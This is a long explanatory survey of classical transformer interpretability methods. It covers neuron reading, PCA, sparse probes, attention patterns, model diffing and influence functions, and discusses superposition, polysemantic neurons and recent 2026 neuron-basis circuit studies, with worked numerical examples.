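# The limits of classical interpretability methods for transformers: neurons, principal components, sparse probes, attention patterns, model diffing and influence functions

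## What do these six methods measure, and what would count as understanding?

Interpretability research on language models tries to explain how a trained neural network turns input text into output text. Training sets billions of internal numbers that nobody chose by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure those numbers implement. Six older families of methods attempt this by examining a model's individual neurons, the main axes along which its internal states vary, small classifiers trained on its neurons, the attention patterns that link one word to another, the differences between two versions of a model, or the training examples behind a given output. Much of the field came to see these methods as giving limited insight, but several groups reopened the question for neurons in 2026.

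All six apply to the same kind of machine, so it helps to know its parts first.

### The parts of a transformer

Today's large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list, a vector, is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

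r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) the output of its MLP, both explained below. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer the model converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores fix the probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over the current token and the ones before it. These weights, which add up to 1, form the head's attention pattern. The head also computes a vector from each of those tokens, averages the vectors using the weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream at the current position. Separate parameters determine the weights and the content of the vectors. In the prompt "The capital of Texas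 is", a head at the last word might put nearly all its weight on "Texas" and bring over either the identity of the state or only the fact that the word is a proper noun, and the attention pattern would look the same in both cases.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) then processes each position separately. It consists of neurons. The simplest kind of neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to get one number, the activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, for a sum of 0.666. The example uses ReLU, a nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666. In a transformer, the activation then scales the neuron's output vector, which is fixed after training,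 and the layer adds the scaled vector to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

### Gated neurons and the sign of an activation

Most current models use a more elaborate neuron. Noam Shazeer proposed several gated designs in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and according to *Prox* (2026) such designs have largely replaced the older ones. The most common is SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists as standard in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write it out for a single neuron, which has three vectors of its own: a gate vector g, an up-projection vector u and an output vector w. If x is the residual stream vector after a rescaling step, then

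activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and the neuron adds activation × w to the residual stream. The dot means multiplying matching entries and summing. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU: it returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, roughly zero when it is large and negative, and a small negative number in between.

The gate mostly sets whether the neuron responds at all, and the up-projection supplies the sign. If g · x is 4, SiLU gives about 3.93. The activation is then about 7.9 if u · x is 2. If u · x is −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. If g · x is −4, the activation stays within about 0.15 of zero for either value of u · x. But when g · x is only slightly negative, SiLU dips below zero and flips the activation's sign. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this matters.

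The sign of a gated neuron's activation has no meaning on its own, because reversing both u and w flips the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The neuron's effect is its activation times its output vector, so a researcher who collects only its highest activations may miss half of what it does, or all of it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 pushes the model towards the token "John" only through negative activations. It does this in two unrelated settings, when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of when the neuron fires, written by the kind of pipeline common in earlier work, doesn't mention John.

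### Directions and axes

A list of n activations is a point in an n-dimensional space called activation space. A direction in that space is a vector, and projecting a point onto it gives one number, which is how far the point lies along that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, uses the standard example from word vectors, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives the vector for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. A basis is a set of axes that gives every point its coordinates. Any space has infinitely many bases, and the model's architecture determines whether one of them is special.

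The residual stream has no privileged basis. Each layer multiplies the stream by one matrix to read from it and multiplies its own output by another to write back. If we rotate the whole space and apply the matching rotation to all those matrices, the model computes the same outputs with different coordinates. A single coordinate of the residual stream, such as entry 17, therefore has no built-in role.

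The same trick fails inside the MLP because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, with two ReLU neurons, applying ReLU to the point (3, −3) gives (3, 0). Rotating the point by 45 degrees first takes it to about (4.2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (3, −3). The results differ, so the choice of axes changes what the network computes. Researchers call such a basis privileged, and its axes here are the neurons.

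Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They needed about a hundredth as many neuron activations as coordinates of the MLP's output, which is a vector in the residual stream's space.

Real residual streams depart slightly from the theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a known pattern in which a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. They rotated a trained model in the way just described, and its performance barely changed. Models trained with random rotations built in performed as well as the ordinary one. They tentatively attribute the large values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates one weight at a time and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored. The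 large values seem to be a by-product of training that the model does not need.

A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means, but the neuron may not have a single clear meaning. Here, a feature is a variable that the model's computation uses, and a concept is a category or quantity that people can name. Features may not correspond to individual neurons because, according to the superposition hypothesis, a network may store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Neither features nor the distances between activations necessarily match human concepts.

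### What goes in and what comes out

In neuron reading, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that produce the most extreme activations in one neuron, and have a person or another language model describe what those passages share. An automated description score measures how well the description predicts when the neuron fires.

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a table of activations, one row per token, with no labels. It returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the table's variation each accounts for. It cannot return more directions than the activation space has dimensions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as a main reason why researchers moved on from PCA.

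A sparse probe needs labels. Researchers collect the activations for many passages, each labeled as German or not, and train a classifier that may use only k neurons. The results are the chosen neurons and the classifier's accuracy. When k is 1, this is a search for a single German neuron.

Attention analysis takes a text as input and outputs one table per head, showing how much weight each position gives to itself and to every earlier position.

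Model diffing compares two related models, often the same model before and after further training, to find the neurons or directions that differ. For example, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a finetuned model with its counterpart in the original, to look for behaviour that the finetuning had hidden in the finetuned model.

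Influence functions score each training example by estimating how much more or less likely a given output of the trained model would have been if that example had counted slightly more in training. The estimate is based on how the model's errors respond to small changes in its parameters, so it doesn't require retraining.

Researchers usually compare several of these methods with a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) approximates each activation vector x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary and each f is the strength of that direction on the current input. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the sum of the strengths, which pushes most strengths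 to zero at any one token. The dictionary can have many more directions than the layer has neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors. Researchers hope that each direction will match one feature even where the neurons mix several. However, the rebuilt activations are imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a 16-million-entry dictionary, after which the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A crosscoder is a similar tool that uses one shared dictionary for two or more models or layers, which makes it useful for model diffing.

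### Four tests of an explanation

All of these methods produce something that looks like an explanation, and it is easy to be too generous to them. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by what it allows people to do: predict a network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some practical goal such as controlling it. Bricken and colleagues are more specific about what they want from a decomposition. People should be able to say when each part is active and what it does downstream, and the parts should account for a significant share of the layer's work. Add a comparison with cheaper methods, and there are four tests that an explanation can pass or fail:

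1. It predicts activations on new inputs.
2. It survives intervention: changing the component changes the output in the way the explanation implies.
3. It covers most of the model's behaviour.
4. It tells us something that simpler means do not.

The first two tests are easy to confuse. Suppose a neuron fires only on French text, so the explanation "French neuron" predicts its activations perfectly. If we set its activation to zero while the model is continuing a French sentence, the model may carry on in equally good French, perhaps because a dozen other neurons do the same job. In that case the explanation fails the second test, because the model does not depend on that neuron to write French.

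The difficulty of the prediction test depends on the passages used for comparison. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test lenient. The description "sport" would do fairly well on it for a neuron that responds only to tennis scores.

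Interventions are usually ablations, which remove a component's activation to see what changes. Setting the activation to zero is simplest, but the rest of the network may never receive a zero there in normal use, so the damage may reflect the unusual input more than the loss of the component. Arora and colleagues mainly use the component's average activation instead. Damage alone also proves little, since removing any heavily used part of a network will hurt something. In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, substituted activations that a model had simulated from the neuron's written description, and measured how much of the damage this undid. For strong activations, it undid 73% of the damage they judged recoverable.

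For coverage, Arora and colleagues use a measure called faithfulness. They keep a chosen set of units, ablate everything else, and see how much of the model's performance is left:

faithfulness = (score with only the chosen units − score with all units ablated) / (score of the full model − score with all units ablated)

If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model scores 1, and the model with only the chosen units intact scores 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. Researchers also ablate the chosen units and keep the rest, which should make performance collapse. A high faithfulness score on verb agreement applies only to that task, and most published explanations cover one similarly narrow task.

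The last test is whether a method is worth using over simpler alternatives. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and found that they generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore much more useful to someone who has no labels. A method can also be tested on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model is an easy way to catch this.

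## Why does a single neuron fire on unrelated inputs?

Early attempts to interpret individual neurons mostly failed to find a single meaning for each one. Researchers kept finding neurons, which they call polysemantic, that fired strongly on several kinds of input with nothing obvious in common. It had been reasonable to hope that each neuron would have its own meaning because the nonlinearity in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately.

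The best-known example comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, according to the original description quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Language models seemed no better. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They rated the interpretability of that model's neurons on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. Nick Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that a 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

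In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, then measured how much of the variation in each neuron's activations its description captured. Only 5,203 descriptions, about 1.7%, captured more than half of it. Cammarata, who started the project at OpenAI, calls this its most generous measure.

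Even a clear pattern in what a neuron fires on could be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset, which Shone and Dunlap list among the reasons the field moved away from neurons. Suppose a neuron fires on any list of people's names. In a collection of sports reports, the passages that activate it most strongly would all be team line-ups, and in a collection of scientific papers they would all be author lists. Either collection alone would suggest too narrow a description of the neuron.

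These models and tools are old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Bricken and colleagues' model had a single layer. The tools relied heavily on a person or GPT-4 summarising the inputs that activated a neuron most. A low score could mean either that the neuron responded to unrelated inputs or that the description was poor.

### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in 2022 that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Their toy network receives a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to rebuild the original:

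h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ projects h onto each direction, which gives one reading per feature, and the bias b adds a constant to each. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

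Take five features and two dimensions. If the features are always active, the network gives perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and drops the other three, much as PCA would. If they are rarely active, it can store all five by spacing their directions evenly, 72 degrees apart. The directions now overlap. Projecting one onto another gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions 144 degrees apart. Here is what happens when only feature 1 is active, at full strength:

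| Feature | Direction | Reading | After a bias of −0.31 and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0 |

The bias and ReLU together remove all of the false readings, which are called interference. They also reduce the true reading to 0.69, but the network can restore it to 1 by making its vectors about 1.2 times as long and its bias −0.45. However, any feature with a strength below 0.31 then gives a reading of zero. Without the ReLU, the network cannot filter out the interference, and a linear version never stores more features than it has dimensions.

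The scheme depends on features being sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength, they partly cancel each other and each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, the output shows feature 2, which is absent, and misses the two that are present. This error matters little if features 1 and 3 are almost never active together. In spaces with many more dimensions than a plane, the interference between any two features can also be far smaller than 0.31, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

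The first coordinate in the table rises for features 1, 2 and 5 and falls for features 3 and 4. However the arrangement is rotated, each coordinate responds to at least four features, because an axis can be perpendicular to at most one of the five directions. If those features included cat faces, car fronts and Korean text, the coordinate would look like a polysemantic neuron.

The toy network's two coordinates are not neurons in the strict sense, because the ReLU acts on the five outputs, not on the two stored numbers. The network is closer to a residual stream, which stores information, than to an MLP layer, which computes with it. Elhage and colleagues did get small networks to compute absolute values in superposition, but they said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks.

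### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs. Superposition is one explanation for it, though people often treat the two as the same thing. A neuron can also look polysemantic for several other reasons.

A network's features may not align with individual neurons even when there are fewer features than neurons. For example, a layer can multiply two inputs, x and y, using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some neurons approximating the first square and others the second. A neuron that helps approximate the first square fires when either x or y is large, so someone who varied one input at a time would call it polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions. Rotating the axes can separate the features in a case like this, but not in superposition, where there are more features than axes.

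The training objective can also favour mixed neurons, as Bricken and colleagues show with a network that has one neuron. The neuron either fires or doesn't, and four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues met the same problem in practice. They eliminated superposition by training models with extremely sparse activations, but the neurons were still not easy to interpret.

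Some features might not be directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, John Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding it at four different strengths steered a language model towards four different tasks. If the size of an activation can matter that much, a neuron might have one role when it fires weakly and another when it fires strongly. Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so the result shows that models can respond this way, but not how often they do so on ordinary text. A more extreme possibility is that a network has no features to find and memorises data much as a hash table does, scattering entries by an arbitrary rule. The known constructions of this kind often need weights so precise that training is unlikely to produce them.

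Finally, the neuron may have one meaning that the researcher doesn't recognise. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics might think that a neuron tracking entropy responds to two unrelated things, heat and the mixing of two gases at the same temperature. The inputs may also be linked by the neuron's effect on the output. The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic because it fires on both the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program, but it has the same effect in both cases. Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs more widely and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

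### Cammarata's rival account

In an informal essay in October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples. Cammarata had helped to find some of them and had believed the standard explanation. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata instead attributed them to faults in the architecture of early models, weak tools, and a tendency of neurons to grow related offshoots.

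The evidence on architecture comes from InceptionV1, where researchers at first found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. According to Cammarata, architectural problems made the later layers overflow, and the tools of the time made the result look worse than it was. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, adding changes from later image models that help deep layers learn, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

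This is a good test of superposition, which attributes mixed neurons to a shortage of neurons. If the same number of neurons, trained on the same images, can each respond only to related inputs, then a shortage can't have forced them to mix. Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smallest models, where superposition predicts that neurons should combine unrelated things, they instead covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car. In larger models, that car neuron split into several neurons for specific cars.

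It's less clear how much this tells us about language models. An image classifier distinguishes a fixed list of categories, while a language model has to deal with almost anything people write about, most of it rare. Superposition appeared in the toy network under these conditions. A change of architecture may also make some features easier to find and others harder. When Anthropic changed the activation function of a language model, the share of neurons with a quickly recognisable meaning rose from 35% to 60%, but its researchers suspected that the change had made some of the remaining features harder to find.

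The essay also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread over a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing the car across those neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata later found that no later layer uses that combination of neurons, and now regards the pattern as ordinary generalisation and composition. This is a serious objection to the example, because storing the car there is of little use if no later layer recovers it. It was also the only example they showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This removes a piece of evidence for superposition in real networks but doesn't show that superposition is absent from them.

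For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends its range in small steps, each building on an earlier one. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated triggers. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 in its original, messy form and followed the least legible neurons through training. They too seemed to extend their range to inputs close to those they already detected.

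With enough intermediate steps, almost any two inputs can look related after the fact, so this account would be much stronger if researchers could predict which new kinds of input a half-trained neuron will come to fire on, and then check. Tracking a neuron through training does at least rule out some explanations that a list of its top passages would allow.

### What the 90% figure measures

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, including those with minor offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

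*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. A gated neuron has opposite effects when it fires positively and negatively, so it makes sense to examine the two poles separately. But this also makes the figures look better. A neuron that does one job with positive activations and an unrelated job with negative ones counts as two clean poles rather than one mixed neuron. Even the share of neurons with two clean poles is lower than the share of clean poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent and 90% of poles were clean, both poles would be clean in 81% of neurons.

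The figures also depend on the threshold below which researchers ignore activations. Cammarata describes a neuron that activates strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. If the threshold is low enough to include the weaker activations, the neuron could be counted as responding to one topic and related material, or to three topics. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures vary with this threshold and with what one views as "one thing", but thinks that lower thresholds mostly add related material.

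Whether a neuron seems to respond to unrelated inputs also depends on the type of threshold. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one token in 100,000 and barely responds to the rest. The top 1% of its activations will include 1,000 of every 100,000 tokens, and 999 of those will be close to noise, so a researcher who examines them will conclude that the neuron's inputs are unrelated. If the researcher counts only activations above half the maximum, the neuron will look clean. Cammarata prefers not to apply one standard to all neurons, and says that about 97% of the neurons in some small, closely studied sets show no arbitrary mixing when only strong activations count.

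There is a reasonable case for concentrating on strong activations, because Tigges and colleagues, in their companion paper to the essay, found that neurons in a related Qwen model have most of their downstream influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept.

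The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 measure different things, so the increase should not be read as progress. The first is the share of neurons for which a short description could capture more than half of the variation in activity. The second is a judgement about how many functions a pole has. A neuron could easily pass the second test and fail the first, for example if it has one function but the strength of its activity varies in ways that no short description captures. Part of the difference may be real, since both the models and the tools have improved, but we can't know how much until someone applies the same measure to both models. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

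Other researchers still hold the older view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), which Anthropic published two months before Cammarata's essay, assumes that neurons are polysemantic and that each one contributes to several features in ways that depend on context.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between these two, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim concerns well-trained models that use nearly all their capacity, because a network with spare capacity has no need for compression. Linsefors gives four reasons, some stronger than others.

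The best-supported claim is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The small language model trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has four MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, so 12,288 neurons write to a stream with 768 dimensions. That is 16 neurons per dimension, and a 32-layer model with the same proportions would have 128. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their output vectors could not all be perpendicular, so different meanings would have to overlap in the stream. This supports only the part of the claim about the stream, which may be crowded whether or not each neuron has a single meaning.

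For the second half, Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise from interference. A network could compensate with some form of error correction, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. The five-feature example makes the worry plausible, since two active features were enough to produce a wrong answer.

A well-known toy network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which would require each neuron to help compute several functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this apparent success to an accidental mixing of the inputs, and found that it disappeared without the mixing. Researchers later removed the connection that caused the mixing and changed the training objective to penalize large errors more heavily. The 50 neurons then did learn to approximate all 100 functions, using overlapping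 groups of five to seven neurons for each function. Training can therefore produce this kind of superposition, but in this experiment it took an objective that language models don't use.

Linsefors's remaining reason comes from a method developed with Bushnaq and colleagues that splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. The method trains the pieces so that as few as possible matter on any given input. If the MLP layers of their small model computed more things than they have neurons, the method should need more pieces than neurons. It used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces available across all 24 matrices, including attention, which is fewer than the 12,288 neurons in the MLP layers alone.

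Bushnaq and colleagues report evidence of two weaknesses in the count. First, a single piece can merge separate mechanisms. They describe a theoretical network that fits 64 small circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, where nothing in the method would favor splitting eight merged pieces into the 64 real ones. In their language model, some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. If every piece did so, the total would be nearly 20,000, more than the number of neurons. Second, the pieces don't fully reproduce the model. When they wholly or partly removed unimportant pieces, the model predicted text only as well as the original did after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on how they removed them. The missing performance could involve many more mechanisms.

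Even if the count is right, individual neurons may not each serve a single mechanism. A layer with fewer mechanisms than neurons could still spread each mechanism over several neurons and use each neuron for several mechanisms, as in the multiplication example. Linsefors could therefore be right about superposition while Cammarata is wrong about neurons.

Linsefors also addresses the objection that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) shows how an MLP can do this, using a formula that builds a fact-storing MLP without training. The number of weights it needs for F facts grows in proportion to F log F, which is the theoretical optimum. Because capacity depends on the number of weights, and each neuron has hundreds or thousands of them, an MLP can store far more facts than it has neurons. The facts then have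 to share neurons, and a neuron that helps recall many facts will fire on unrelated inputs. Whether that counts as superposition depends on whether each fact is a feature in its own right.

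## Can a language model be explained neuron by neuron?

The passages that activate the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seem to have little in common, but the neuron's effect on the output is simple. Much recent work on neurons starts from their effects on the output. Researchers have found small sets of neurons that control narrow behaviours, and short descriptions that predict many of the strongest activations. They have not explained most of what a model does on an ordinary prompt, and critics doubt that the clearest results carry over to other models or to unusual text.

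### Reading a neuron's output

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, looked at both sides of a neuron early on. They described an MLP layer as a memory with thousands of entries, one per neuron. A neuron's input weights are the key k and its output vector is the value v. Leaving out constant terms, the layer turns a residual stream vector x into

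MLP(x) = ReLU(x · k₁) v₁ + ReLU(x · k₂) v₂ + …

The better x matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the stream. Gated neurons have a more complicated key but the same kind of value.

To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most and noted every pattern that at least three fragments shared. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. That average doesn't show whether the neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron with several patterns need not have several unrelated meanings. For example, the fragments for one neuron were about the military and also ended in "base" or "bases".

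For the values, they multiplied each output vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, to rank the words that the neuron promotes. They then checked whether the top word was the next word after the fragment that activated the neuron most. In the lower ten layers it almost never was. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times higher than chance but still a small minority of neurons. In one of the clear cases, a neuron in layer 15 had "each" as its top word, and 68% of the 50 fragments that activated it most continued with "each".

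The low rate may partly reflect how they read the vectors. Applying the model's last step to a vector from layer 3 assumes that layer 3 uses the same coordinates as the final layer, which Geva and colleagues themselves call naive. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returned to the same formula and reached the conclusion in its title. Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with a newer tool, the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens interprets a vector by its average downstream effect on the words the model may produce.

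Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to studying neurons by using this tool and by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One objection is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, but that figure counts only neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at once. It could miss a gated neuron that promotes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when its activation is negative.

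Another objection is that each layer might represent concepts in its own way. Researchers would then need a separate dictionary for every layer and would struggle to relate a neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which fits the picture of the residual stream as a shared channel but allows for exceptions.

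Their last finding is that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher could therefore often work out from these neurons how the model recalls the fact, even though editing a single neuron would rarely remove it. How much this explains depends on how strictly one judges "related". A neuron for Texan cities has an obvious part in recalling that Austin is the capital of Texas, while a neuron for American geography in general would also count as related but would explain much less.

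### Small circuits for narrow tasks

An output vector shows what a neuron can contribute, but not whether the model depends on it for a given behaviour. Arora and colleagues addressed this by tracing circuits, which are sets of units that together produce a behaviour. They mainly tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, including sentences with a distracting noun, such as "cars" in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured how much higher the model scored the correct verb form than the wrong one.

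They used 300 pairs of sentences to select the neurons. The two sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the importance of a neuron is

attribution = (activation on the sentence − activation on its counterpart) × (change in the score per unit of activation)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and each extra unit raises the lead of "are" over "is" by 0.2. Its attribution is then (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. Arora and colleagues kept the neurons with the highest attributions, set all others to their average activation, and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs.

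The second factor is hard to estimate. In a deep network, a small change in one activation can have a very different effect from a large change, so simple estimates are noisy. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the estimate over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which holds the network's nonlinear parts fixed at their values on the current input, for example by treating the attention weights as constants. The simplified network is linear, so one backward pass through it gives an estimate for every neuron. They used the simplified network only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

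With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and around 100 were enough to control the model's behaviour, out of roughly 459,000 in the model. These circuit sizes count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons could be even lower. Circuits built from SAE features were about the same size. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output as the baseline instead of its neurons, and the output's coordinates have no special role. Neurons also have the advantage that their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, whereas an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly and leaves an error that nobody can interpret.

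This is strong evidence about a simple task. Arora and colleagues also tested a task that takes two steps of reasoning, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. For this question they found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out 23 whose automated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the steps that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model using a learned dictionary.

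They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant to see whether the output changed as the labels implied. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, but scaling the "state" group did not. Changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions.

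The interventions show that some readable neurons do what their descriptions suggest. But Arora and colleagues knew which steps they were looking for when they chose the 23, and their explanation does not cover the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How many neurons does a model need?

Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations throughout Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, without focusing on a particular task. This is a mixture-of-experts model, so its MLP layers consist of many small MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. Together, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer. They kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts text,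 rose by only 2.9%.

If most activations hardly matter, researchers can concentrate on the few that do. However, the 92.2% figure leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. inneratom-ai calculated that, with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule. When all the neurons are ranked together, the model still needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

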